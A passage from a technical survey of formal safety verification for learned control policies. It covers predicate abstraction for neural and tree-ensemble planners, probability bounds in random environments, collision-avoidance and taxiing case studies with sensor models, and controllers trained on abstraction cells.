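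The 2024 version also ends a run when the policy reaches its goal, so an unsafe state after the goal no longer counts as a violation. This did not change any verdict.

### Decision trees in place of networks

The CEGAR loop works for any policy, neural network or not, as long as a solver can determine whether the policy chooses a given action somewhere in a block. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to groups of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x is less than 3, and ends in a score for an action. The policy adds up each action's scores across all the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

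The researchers trained the trees to imitate neural policies. In most tasks, the trees almost always chose the same actions as the networks and reached the goal about as often. With one exception, verification was faster for the trees, often by orders of magnitude. The program proved some tree policies safe within seconds but timed out on the networks they imitated.

A proof about the trees does not carry over to the network, however. In a robot navigation task, trees trained on an unsafe network were safe, because they turned the robot in the last step before a wall, where the network kept it going. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training. The task also had real-valued variables and therefore infinitely many states, so the argument that the loop must end did not apply, but the loop still found proofs. For one safe network, finding the proof took about the same time however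 far from the wall the robot started, because the proof depended only on what the network does close to the wall.

Tree policies may not need predicates. Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), store the exact set of reached states in binary decision diagrams and extend it step by step until it stops growing. Their best version settled 27 of 30 tree policies, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction, and was much faster on the larger tasks. For one policy that moves six blocks, it took 138 seconds instead of 3,153. The method works because a tree's decisions are simple enough to write into the diagram. It requires no choice of abstraction, but it still takes the model of the task as given.

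### What people still choose

The loop chooses predicates over state variables that people have defined, and never adds new ones. In the original Transport task, all three neural policies were unsafe. Jain and colleagues added a variable that counts the packages to the left of the truck, which made it easier to train safe policies. Schubert and Höller list all four tree policies for this version as safe. The improvement came from giving the policies better information, which refining the old model could not have done.

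People also write the unsafe condition, and a proof covers only that condition. Jain and colleagues left out the sliding-tiles puzzle because its neural policies never reached the goal. One of the 13 safety proofs in the 2024 rerun is for one of these policies, so the verifier correctly certified as safe a controller that never solves its puzzle.

The unsafe condition also affects the predicates, because the weakest preconditions are computed starting from it. If it combines two variables, as in "x + y ≥ 9", the predicates derived from it can too. Witness splitting, by contrast, always produces thresholds on single variables, so its blocks are boxes. This suits decision trees, whose tests are also thresholds on single variables, but a neural network's decision boundary can be slanted.

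The robot's start states happened to fit inside a box. Suppose instead that a run can start in any state with a charged battery and x + y ≤ 6. The single slanted predicate "x + y ≥ 7" would then replace many thresholds, as in the earlier example with position and speed. A proof using only thresholds would need eight. For example, it would need "x ≥ 4" because the network rests in (3, 3) and sprints in (4, 3), and no other threshold separates these two states. If both variables ranged from 0 to 50 and the network sprinted at a sum of 70 or more, the corresponding proof would need 62 thresholds.

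The solvers accept slanted predicates, which combine variables, so the restriction to boxes comes from the researchers' splitting rule. For future work, Vinzent and colleagues suggest looking for the closest state on the other side of the network's decision boundary. This could put the cuts in better places, but the blocks would remain boxes unless the rule also allowed slanted predicates.

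## Policies in random environments: how the abstraction widens a probability bound

When outcomes are random, the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" from the planning studies are of little use to an engineer because they don't distinguish rare harm from frequent harm. The probability of harm is more useful, and an abstraction gives it as an interval.

### Merging two risks

A vehicle has to take a bend. The road is dry with probability 0.8 and icy with probability 0.2. The vehicle skids off with probability 0.01 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice, so the overall probability of harm is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.028.

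If the abstraction has a single block for "at the bend", whether or not the road is icy, a sound method must allow for both cases and can conclude only that the probability of harm lies between 0.01 and 0.1. These bounds prove a limit of 0.2 and refute a limit of 0.005, but leave a limit of 0.05 undecided. Splitting the block with the predicate "the road is icy" gives a probability of exactly 0.028, which proves the limit of 0.05.

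The interval widens if the vehicle takes several bends, each dry or icy independently of the others:

| Bends | Merged block | Split block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.18 to 0.88 | 0.43 |

These are not statistical confidence intervals, because nobody has sampled anything. If the model is right, the true probability is certain to lie inside.

Merging states turns the model into a Markov decision process. In the design of ACAS Xu, the choices in such a process were the aircraft's manoeuvres. Here, an imagined adversary chooses which of the merged states the vehicle is in. The most harmful adversary gives the upper end of the probability interval, which is all a safety proof needs, and the least harmful one gives the lower end.

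### Boxes and faulty actions

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart. The networks always choose the same action in the same state, but the hardware is unreliable and executes each action twice with probability 0.2. The abstract states are boxes, with one interval per state variable. The program works as follows:

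1. Take a box of start states and bound the network's output over it. Where the bounds leave the action open, halve the box, and continue until the network chooses a single action throughout each piece.
2. Move each piece forward with interval arithmetic, once for the normal action (probability 0.8) and once for the doubled action (probability 0.2).
3. Repeat this from the new boxes for a fixed number of steps. Then compute the highest probability of failure that any adversary can achieve.

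A box counts as failed if it contains even one failure state, so the result is an upper bound on the probability of failure. To tighten it, the program splits the start boxes whose bound is too high and rebuilds the model with the smaller boxes.

The experiments covered seven steps. The pendulum model had about 160,000 abstract states at first and 225,000 after 50 refinements, and its computation took roughly 50 minutes. The cart model had up to 75,000 states and took roughly 30 minutes. At least one fault occurs in 79 percent of seven-step runs. The bound was still 0 for some of the pendulum's start states, so no combination of faults makes it fail from those states within seven steps. Refinement enlarged this set of states.

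### When the policy itself is random

Some policies output a probability for each action and then draw one at random. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to these policies. The program computes a range for each action's probability over the whole abstract state. Splitting a box until only one action remains no longer works, because the probabilities change gradually from state to state.

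This produces an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The adversary may pick any values within the ranges that add up to 1. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.6 to 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.2 to 0.4, and that harm follows with probability 0.01 after braking and 0.3 after accelerating. In the worst case, the policy brakes with probability 0.6, and the probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.126. In the best case, it brakes with probability 0.8, and the probability of harm is 0.068. Splitting the abstract state can narrow both ranges and bring these two results closer together.

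The 2022 method also allows shapes other than boxes. A template polyhedron is the set of points x that satisfy

d₁·x ≤ b₁, …, dₘ·x ≤ bₘ,

where the directions d₁, …, dₘ are the same for every abstract state and only the bounds b₁, …, bₘ vary. If the directions run along the axes, the polyhedra are boxes. Adding the diagonals gives octagons, which can express a condition such as "position plus speed is at most 8" exactly.

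Bacci and Parker picked the directions themselves, and the program computes where to split along them. It uses a measure called cross-entropy to find a cut that separates states where the policy is likely to take an action from states where it is unlikely to. Refinement does not change the directions, so running it longer does not improve a poor template.

The choice of template can decide whether a bound is useful. Suppose that in the states reached so far, position and speed are both at least 0 and add up to at most 8, and that a sum of 12 or more counts as failure. The smallest box around these states also contains position 8 with speed 8, so the whole box counts as failed and the upper bound on its failure probability is 1. An octagon describes the same states exactly and contains no failure state. As in the 2020 paper, only the upper bounds are guaranteed.

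Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, avoid the ranges by changing the policy. They divide the state space into finitely many "decision units" before training, and train the network on these units instead of on exact states. All states in a unit then get the same action probabilities, which one run of the network computes, much as one run gave the advisory for a whole cell in Bak and Tran's rounded controller. In the braking example, the range from 0.6 to 0.8 would shrink to a single number. Yang and colleagues also reuse abstract states built from these units, which keeps the model smaller. They report tighter upper bounds over longer runs than the previous best method. However, their guarantee covers only policies trained in this way, and the units have to be chosen before anyone knows what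 the policy will do.

### A counterexample made of many paths

Vinzent and colleagues (2026) extended policy predicate abstraction to random outcomes. Their policies choose actions deterministically, but an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The proofs cover runs of any length, whereas Bacci and Parker's cover a fixed number of steps. A policy is unsafe if, from at least one start state, the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a given limit.

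In a random environment, a single path to an unsafe state may be too unlikely to refute a policy. A counterexample is instead a set of such paths from one abstract start state whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. The set can be spurious even if every path in it is real.

For example, a robot starts with a light load (x = 1) or a heavy one (x = 3). It then crosses the left or the right bridge, each with probability 0.5. The left bridge breaks under the heavy load, and wind on the right bridge overturns a robot with the light load, so the probability of harm is 0.5 from either start state. An abstraction that includes the bridge but leaves out the load adds the probabilities of both paths to harm and gets 1, even though no single start state allows both paths. If the limit is 0.6, the robot therefore appears to violate it.

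The program fixes this by separating the start states. It takes one start state for each path and adds thresholds between their values, in this case "x ≤ 1". Each start block then has a probability of 0.5, which proves that the limit of 0.6 holds.

The network's choices can cause the same problem, which makes four kinds of spurious counterexample in total:

| | Ruled out by the task | Ruled out by the network |
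|---|---|---|
| One path | no run can follow it | a run could follow it, but the network chooses another action |
| A set of paths | no start state allows enough of the paths | a start state would allow enough of them, but the network does not take them all from there |

The single-path problems also occur in non-probabilistic refinement. To find a counterexample, the program collects paths from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the limit. It examines the task's rules before the network's choices. The final check considers only one promising subset of the paths, so it can miss a real violation. If it does, the program refines the abstraction more than necessary, but its eventual verdict is still correct.

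The program can also search for the probability itself. It raises or lowers the limit in steps of 0.05 until the lower and upper bounds are at most 0.05 apart, keeping its predicates from one limit to the next. If it runs out of time, the bounds it has reached are still valid.

### Results on 32 policies

Vinzent and colleagues changed their earlier tasks so that chance affects safety. Blocks can fall onto a table that must not hold too many of them. Tiles can slip into unsafe positions, and a truck carrying more than one package may drop one. With 12 hours and 4 gigabytes per run, the program narrowed the interval to the required width for 16 of 32 instances. The results table shows a selection.

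| Policy | Neurons per layer | Probability of harm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignores costs | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks, ignores costs | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 8 blocks, ignores costs | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 blocks, reads costs, filter for impossible actions | 32 | 0.17 to 0.44 | over the limit |
| Transport | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | over the limit |

Ten of the 16 completed analyses ended with a lower bound of 0.95 or more. These intervals are narrow, but they show that the policies are dangerous, and their upper bound of 1 is trivial. Only 9 of the 32 instances have an upper bound below 1, and 8 of those involve four blocks. It was evidently easier to find enough real paths to show that a policy is dangerous than to prove that its risk is limited. On all four Transport instances, the program found real paths to harm but could not rule out that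 harm is certain.

Every lower bound in the experiment is above 0, so a yes-or-no verifier with unlimited time would label all 32 policies unsafe. An engineer could not then tell the policy with a risk below 0.19 from those with a risk above 0.95.

The limit also affects how fine the abstraction has to be. For one four-block policy whose risk lies between 0.27 and 0.28, proving a limit of 0.5 took 399 seconds and proving a limit of 0.3 took 805. Large sets of paths were another obstacle. Six of the eight instances that required collecting more than 10,000 paths ran out of time or memory. Most of them involved filters that restrict the policy to possible actions.

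Vinzent and colleagues also translated the problems for five general probabilistic model checkers. Among all the tools and configurations, only one solved any instance. It took 180 seconds to solve a single six-block instance, while the specialised program needed less than 80. None of the five tools accepts a neural network as input, so the researchers had to encode each network as part of the system, in some cases with rounded values.

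### Cell size and the probability of a collision

The effect of the abstraction is easiest to see where researchers refined it step by step and left everything else unchanged. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, did this for networks from VerticalCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of Reluplex.)

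In their model, a pilot responds to each advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. The intruder accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability. The researchers divided altitudes, climb rates and time into cells and used a verifier to find the set A(c) of advisories that the network might give somewhere in cell c. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ(c, a) is the set of cells that this outcome can lead to under advisory a, then the bound for the cell is

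P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ(c, a) of P(c′).

Cells that overlap a near mid-air collision get the value 1. Both maxima can make the bound too high. The outer one uses the worst advisory in the cell, even if the network gives it only in a small corner. The inner one uses the most dangerous cell that each outcome can reach. If an outcome can lead to cells with risks of 0.03 and 0.13, for instance, the calculation always uses 0.13.

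Katz and colleagues first made the cells small only where the network's advisory changes. They then split cells whose possible next cells differed in risk by more than a threshold. The table gives the highest probability, 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, of a near mid-air collision in a simplified version where the intruder's vertical speed is fixed.

| Where cells are split | Cells | Time | Upper bound |
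|---|---|---|---|
| where the advisory changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| also where next risks differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| also where next risks differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| also where next risks differ by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| also where the risks of possible advisories differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The networks and the assumptions about the aircraft are the same in every row. Representing the network's decisions accurately did not help on its own, because the cells were still too coarse to track the aircraft's motion. Using small cells everywhere would also have worked, but it would have required 236 million cells.

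For the full model, the computation took about ten days and gave a bound of 0.0605 for the worst cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. When both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. In the plotted cases, the bounds were close to the collision rates in simulations, so further splitting could probably lower the bounds only a little.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed probabilities, including the 20 percent chance of a wrong response. Katz and colleagues describe their pilot model as conservative and plan to try others. For language-model agents, researchers estimate such probabilities from records of past runs, which adds sampling error.

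Refinement can make a bound depend more on assumptions of this kind. At the bend, the exact value of 0.028 is correct only if the probability of ice is 0.2. If ice is twice as common, the risk is 0.046. The wide interval from 0.01 to 0.1 still contains this value, because it does not depend on the probability of ice. An engineer who knows only that ice has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 can put that range into an interval Markov decision process, which gives a risk between 0.019 and 0.046. The engineer can then prove that the risk stays below the limit of 0.05 without an exact figure for ice.

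## Cars and aircraft that steer by sensors: who models the sensor

In nearly all the studies so far, the controller received the state of the system as exact numbers for position, speed or heading. A real car or aircraft has to estimate its state from sensor readings, so a proof about the closed loop also needs a model of the sensor that specifies which readings the controller can receive in each state.

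### Following continuous motion

A controller usually makes decisions at fixed intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds. In between, the vehicle moves continuously according to differential equations. Verification tools handle this by computing reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in at a given time. For each control period, a tool takes three steps:

1. Bound the controller's output over the current set of states.
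2. Enclose all the motion up to the next decision, so that the analysis also covers collisions between two decisions.
3. Take the states at the end of the period as the new current set, and return to step 1.

Any overestimate in the computed set carries over into the next step. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane, and the controller moves it back by half that distance at each step. A vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within a millimetre after ten steps. An analysis that bounds position and correction separately puts x in [−1, 1] and the correction in [−0.5, 0.5], so the next position lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, its set extends 58 metres to either side. The set grows because the intervals don't record that the correction depends on x, the same kind of loss as with the |x| network.

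Taylor models avoid most of this loss. They describe the current state as a polynomial in the start state and time, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. In the example, the polynomial after one step is x/2, which preserves the dependence. The error interval still grows when the tool drops higher-order terms, but it grows more slowly if the tool splits the start set into small pieces and analyses each separately.

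Experts choose many of the settings by hand. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 control problems in an annual friendly competition. The developers of one tool, JuliaReach, set an error tolerance and two polynomial orders for each problem. For a cart with a rotating weight, they split the set of starting states into 240 boxes for one controller and left it whole for two others. The table shows some results for three of the tools, with the number of pieces where the developers report a uniform split.

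| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, first controller | no verdict | 67 s (225 pieces) | 825 s (72 pieces) |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024 pieces) | no verdict |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s (640 pieces) | no verdict |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 s | 22 s (25 pieces) | 8 s |

No tool proved a spacecraft docking manoeuvre safe for the full set of start states. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's developers wrote that its reachable set "explodes" over time. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the range of start speeds. Across all 12 problems, the verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025.

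One disagreement came from a modelling assumption. Three of the tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time, while the fourth, immrax, found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results can be correct, because immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals and so analyses a different system.

The networks in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, and each takes the state itself as input, in at most 12 numbers. None of the 12 problems includes a model of a sensor.

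### A racing car with a laser scanner

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified networks that steer a small racing car through hallways using a laser scanner. The scanner sends out 1,081 rays over an arc of 270 degrees and measures how far each travels, up to 5 metres, before it hits an obstacle. The network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times per second. The car's top speed is about 2.4 metres per second.

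The scanner model is simple geometry. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle α from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos α. This is still hard to analyse, because a small uncertainty in the heading can have a large effect on the reading. For a wall 1 metre away, an error of 1 degree changes the reading of a perpendicular ray by less than a millimetre, but at 75 degrees from the perpendicular the reading could be anywhere from 3.63 to 4.13 metres. Near a corner, the uncertainty can also mean that a ray might hit either of two walls, so the analysis has to cover both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

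The researchers adapted the system to what their tool, Verisig, could handle. They gave the networks only 21, 41 or 61 rays and used smooth activation functions because Verisig requires them. They ignored the car's sideways slip, whose formula most verification tools do not support. In training, they penalised sharp steering on the straights, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

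The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide and drives for 7 seconds, rounding one corner. It must never come within 30 centimetres of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues first split the strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, then into pieces of 0.2 or 0.1 centimetres if the proof failed. With 21 rays, they proved 7 of 12 controllers safe, taking an average of one to two and a half hours per piece. The proof attempts for four other controllers exceeded the time limit, and the software crashed on the last. With 41 rays, the best result was a proof for 98 of 100 pieces, and with 61 rays no proof succeeded.

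Verifying the networks took only about 10 percent of the computing time. The models of the car and the scanner took up the rest, so a faster network verifier alone would have saved little time.

### The verified controllers on a real car

Ivanov and colleagues then used these controllers to drive a real car through a hallway of the same dimensions. Unlike the modeled hallway, it had reflective surfaces. When such a surface deflects a ray, the scanner registers free space in that direction. The researchers made ten runs per controller with most of these surfaces covered and ten more with them uncovered.

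| Controllers with 21 rays | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 proved safe with 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 proved safe with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One controller with a safety proof crashed in all ten runs where the surfaces were uncovered. The proof was correct for a scanner that always measures the distance to the wall, but the real scanner did not always measure it.

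Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. Their figures do not clearly support this, since 91 percent of runs were safe with verified controllers and 90 percent with controllers that had no proof. The similar rates don't count against the proofs either, because a controller without a proof may also be safe in the model.

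The size of the pieces was more informative. Controllers that needed smaller pieces tend to be more sensitive to their inputs, which may explain why the two in the second row did so badly with faulty readings. But the training method could also be responsible, because the five controllers in the first row came from one training algorithm and the two in the second row from another. The controller on which the software crashed came from the same algorithm as the first five, and it too drove safely in 9 of 10 uncovered runs.

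The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. One of the verified controllers was then safe in only 24 percent of runs, and another in 83 percent. The researchers could not train a controller that handled the missing rays.

A better sensor model can include these faults. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a real scan from this car as an ideal scan with adversarial noise. A verifier can then find the crash as a real counterexample. Someone still has to decide how many rays can fail at once. If the model allows all of them to fail at any time, the car has to drive without usable sensor data, and proving any controller safe is nearly impossible.

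### Two replacements for a camera

A camera image depends on light, weather and marks on the ground as well as geometry, so geometry alone cannot predict it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might encounter. Researchers have tried several approaches on aircraft taxiing. Boeing is developing an experimental taxiing system that uses a network called TaxiNet. The network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller then steers using these two estimates.

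In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a network that generates images, and analysed a much smaller network for the same task. (Sydney Katz also led the VerticalCAS study.) In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced both the camera and TaxiNet with a table of error probabilities.

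| | Image generator | Error table |
|---|---|---|
| Images the network receives | 8 × 16 pixels, greyscale | 360 × 200 pixels, colour |
| Data behind the replacement | 10,000 simulator images | 11,108 test images |
| Combinations of position and heading | 16,384 cells | 15 |
| Result | guarantee for all generated images | probability of an error |

The image generator comes from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator takes four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two extra numbers that account for differences such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. The generator and the taxiing network are joined into a single network with 4 inputs instead of 128. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over all positions and headings in the cell and all values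 of the extra numbers. The rest of the proof works like the proofs for aircraft collision avoidance.

Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft heading within 10 degrees of the runway's direction reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge that point outwards, many of which probably can't turn in time.

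These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. It is unlikely to reproduce the training images exactly, so the proof may not strictly cover even those. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image is from the closest generated one. After their first verification results, they narrowed the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. They report that this hardly affected the match with the training images. All of the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for future work.

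The error table requires no model of images at all. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on the test images and counted its estimates for each true state. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

An aircraft heading straight gets a correct estimate with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. With such probabilities for position and heading, the closed loop becomes a small random process that a model checker can analyse in less than 0.1 seconds. The size of the table of probabilities depends on the number of possible estimates, so a network with far more neurons would not make it larger.

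For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and heads straight, the published model gives a 0.9 percent probability of leaving the taxiway within three control steps and a 1.7 percent probability of turning more than 35 degrees away. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image and takes another if the network's internal activity resembles its activity during earlier errors. The guard rejected 18 percent of the test images and lowered the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.8 percent.

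These figures assume that the test images are representative, that conditions do not change, and that errors at successive steps are independent. Independence can matter a great deal. Suppose glare causes a wrong estimate with probability 0.1, and an accident requires three wrong estimates in a row. The probability of three in a row is 0.001 if the errors are independent, but 0.1 if the glare lasts for all three images.

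Zeros in the table are also uncertain. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true error rate could still be about 0.1 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals to account for the limited data. They could do this for only three control steps, and only by leaving out errors that never occurred in the test.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much conditions can change the table. For one combination of position and heading, TaxiNet classified 964 images of bright scenes correctly and gave 44 a particular wrong heading. In dark scenes, it classified 499 correctly and gave 621 that same wrong heading.

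The paper therefore uses a separate table for each lighting condition. It looks for a limit ε such that if the probability of an error at the next step is at most ε under every condition, this remains true after a safe step under any of them. This is an inductive invariant for probabilities. With ε = 0.001, for example, the probability of an error within 100 steps is at most 9.5 percent, however the light changes between the listed conditions. This bound does not cover fog, which would need its own table.

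### Deriving what perception has to get right

Instead of modelling the camera, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, computed what the camera and network must achieve to keep the aircraft safe. They looked for the weakest assumption A, defined by the condition that for every possible perception component N,

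the aircraft and controller are safe together with N exactly when N satisfies A.

The method resembles the backward computation on the track:

1. Allow every estimate in every state, however wrong, and find the runs that end in an error.
2. Work backwards. If a state leads to an error whatever the perception component does, count that state as an error too.
3. Group the runs that the perception component cannot tell apart. Forbid an estimate if it could lead to an error in any run of the group.

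The weakest assumption is the set of estimate sequences that remain allowed. In the coarsest version, with three positions and three headings, the model of the aircraft and controller has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds.

The assumption allows harmless mistakes. If the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and heading right, it has to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do so, and only one of these is correct. According to the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured, TaxiNet gives the correct estimate in this state 31 percent of the time, but a safe one 74 percent of the time. Counting every incorrect estimate as dangerous would therefore overstate the danger. Their industry partner uses conditions like this to work out requirements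 for the network.

In the remaining 26 percent of cases, the network violates the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove such an assumption for a real camera and network. They propose checking it during operation with a monitor that aborts when the network's sequence of estimates violates the assumption. With the monitor, the system is provably safe within the model, whatever images the camera produces.

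This proof still depends on modelling assumptions, but they concern the aircraft instead of the camera. The monitor doesn't receive the aircraft's true position but can track it, because in the model each estimate determines a command and each command determines the next position. The seven states of the smallest assumption match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach without an error. If a crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways, the monitor tracks the wrong position and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also requires that aborting is safe.

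The monitor would also interrupt the aircraft often. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. A monitor can thus guarantee safety with a poor network, but the aircraft may not travel far before an abort.

### How far discrete models can go

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* and call methods based on discrete models of the environment "the most formal but least scalable". They rate reachable-set methods as moderately scalable. The most scalable methods in their ranking use certificate functions, which assign a number to each state to prove safety.

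The taxiing studies support this judgement on the number of state variables, but not on the size of the network. Katz and colleagues needed 128 × 128 cells for position and heading, and six variables at the same resolution would require 4.4 trillion. An error table or a derived assumption can stand in for a network of any size, so TaxiNet's 24 layers did not prevent the use of a discrete model. Verisig, by contrast, had difficulty with two layers of 128 neurons and 41 laser rays.

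Manganaris and colleagues expect verification to reach realistic robots by giving up some of its strong guarantees. They consider probabilistic models combined with checks during operation the most feasible approach for long tasks in uncertain surroundings, even if each guarantee covers only a short time. For a taxiing aircraft, such a check could use recent images to update the error table when the light changes, but it would need another source for the true position, such as satellite navigation, to identify which estimates were wrong.

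## Controllers trained to fit an abstraction chosen beforehand

Most of the researchers discussed so far trained a controller first and then looked for an abstraction in which they could prove it safe. Engineers can instead divide the state space into cells first and then train a controller that takes the same action everywhere in a cell, as Yang and colleagues did with their decision units. One run of the network then gives the action for the whole cell.

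On the track, the predicates "x ≥ 9" and "x ≥ 5" gave the cells {0,…,4}, {5,…,8} and {9, 10}, and the proof failed. A controller trained on these cells must take the same action at 5, 6, 7 and 8. If it moves right in the first cell and stays put in the second, the vehicle stops at 5, and the same two predicates are now enough for a proof. However, the vehicle stops two positions earlier than before. Splitting the middle cell into {5, 6} and {7, 8} would let it continue to 7.

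Such cells describe the controller's choices exactly, which rules out spurious paths that depend on an action the network would not choose. Spurious paths can still arise because states in the same cell can move to different cells.

### Refining the grid during training

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, let failed proofs decide how fine the cells should be. Their loop has four steps:

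1. Divide the range of each state variable into equal intervals, which gives a grid of boxes.
2. Train a network that receives the limits of the current box instead of the exact state. With two state variables, it has four inputs.
3. Build a finite model of the closed loop. For each reachable box, run the network once, enclose all possible next states in a new box, and add a transition to every grid box that the new one overlaps. Then run a model checker on the required properties.
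4. If a property fails, halve the boxes where it fails and resume training on the finer grid.

One of their tasks is the mountain car, which has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. If the network pushes the car with force 0.001 throughout the box with positions p from 0 to 0.2 and speeds v from 0 to 0.02, the next position, p + v, lies between 0 and 0.22. The next speed, v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p), lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189. If all grid boxes have the same size, the box formed by these ranges overlaps four of them, so the model gets four transitions from the original box.

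The loop does not check whether a counterexample is real. This check matters for a fixed network, because a real counterexample proves that the network is unsafe. Here, training continues whether the counterexample is real or spurious. Jin and colleagues accept some unnecessary rounds in exchange for skipping the check. They also lose the guarantee that refinement eventually ends, because the argument for a fixed policy does not apply to one that changes in every round.

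To limit the number of pieces, the program cuts only along the variables that appear in the property. For "the car eventually reaches the hilltop", the only such variable is position. If a box fails because it contains both slow and fast cars, cuts along position will never separate them, so training has to find a policy that works for both.

### Sixteen proofs and a comparison

Jin and colleagues tested nine properties across six control tasks, each with two to four state variables. Three properties require the system to reach its goal eventually, so a controller cannot pass them by doing nothing, which is how some of the planning policies passed their checks. The researchers also trained ordinary networks for the same tasks and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a later version of the tool used for the racing car. The table shows a selection of the results. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear systems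 from a textbook, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm.

| Task and network | Property | Trained on cells | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 × 16 neurons | reaches the hilltop | proved, 27 s | proved, 46 s |
| Mountain car, 2 × 200 | reaches the hilltop | proved, 29 s | proved, 3,709 s |
| B1, 2 × 20 | reaches the target | proved, 89 s | proved, 5 s |
| B2, 2 × 20 | reaches the target | proved, 1 s | no verdict, 27 violations in simulation |
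| Cart-pole, 3 × 64 | pole and cart stay within limits | proved, 3,266 s | not supported, 12 violations in simulation |
| Tora, 3 × 200 | stays within limits | proved, 1,242 s | proved, 6,829 s |

The times are averages per round of the loop, so the total is higher wherever the loop needed several rounds.

The program proved all 16 combinations of network and property, compared with 8 for ordinary training. Not all of this difference can be attributed to the cells, because in six of the eight unproved cases Verisig 2.0 did not support the problem. In the other two, simulated runs violated the property, so no tool could have proved it.

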